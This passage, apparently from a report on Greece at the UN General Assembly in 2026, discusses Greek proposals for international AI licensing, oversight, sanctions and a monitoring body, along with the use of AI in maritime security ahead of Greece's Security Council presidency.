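Greece's foreign minister, Giorgos Gerapetritis, was more specific at a separate event in New York, which Greek outlets reported on 26 September. Greece and India organised the event to discuss AI, emerging technologies and international security, with an emphasis on the sea, and Gerapetritis chaired it with his Indian counterpart, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar.

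According to Sofokleousin, Mitsotakis asked for a strong international framework with rules on licensing, oversight and sanctions, and for an international body to follow how AI develops. He also said that technology can strengthen human judgement but cannot replace human responsibility, and that international law, including the laws of war and human rights law, must govern AI. Lykavitos (2026) quoted his argument for outside control, that nobody should be under the illusion that those working in AI can regulate themselves.

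Licensing would go well beyond what the UN has set up. It would require an authority that could refuse developers or users permission to go ahead, and sanctions would need someone to enforce them. The body Gerapetritis described would monitor AI, which is closer to the work of the UN's scientific panel. It is unclear whether he wanted the same body to issue licences or would leave that to governments. He spoke for Greece as foreign minister, but he made these proposals at a side event, and they were not part of Mitsotakis's speech.

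Gerapetritis also said that AI could give earlier warning of threats at sea, make navigation safer and help protect critical maritime infrastructure. This fitted the plans for Greece's presidency of the Security Council in October 2026. Mitsotakis had told the Assembly that maritime security, including the challenges that emerging technologies bring, would remain a "high priority" during that month. AI might have a part in that agenda, but his announcement is not evidence that the Council went on to hold a meeting about AI.
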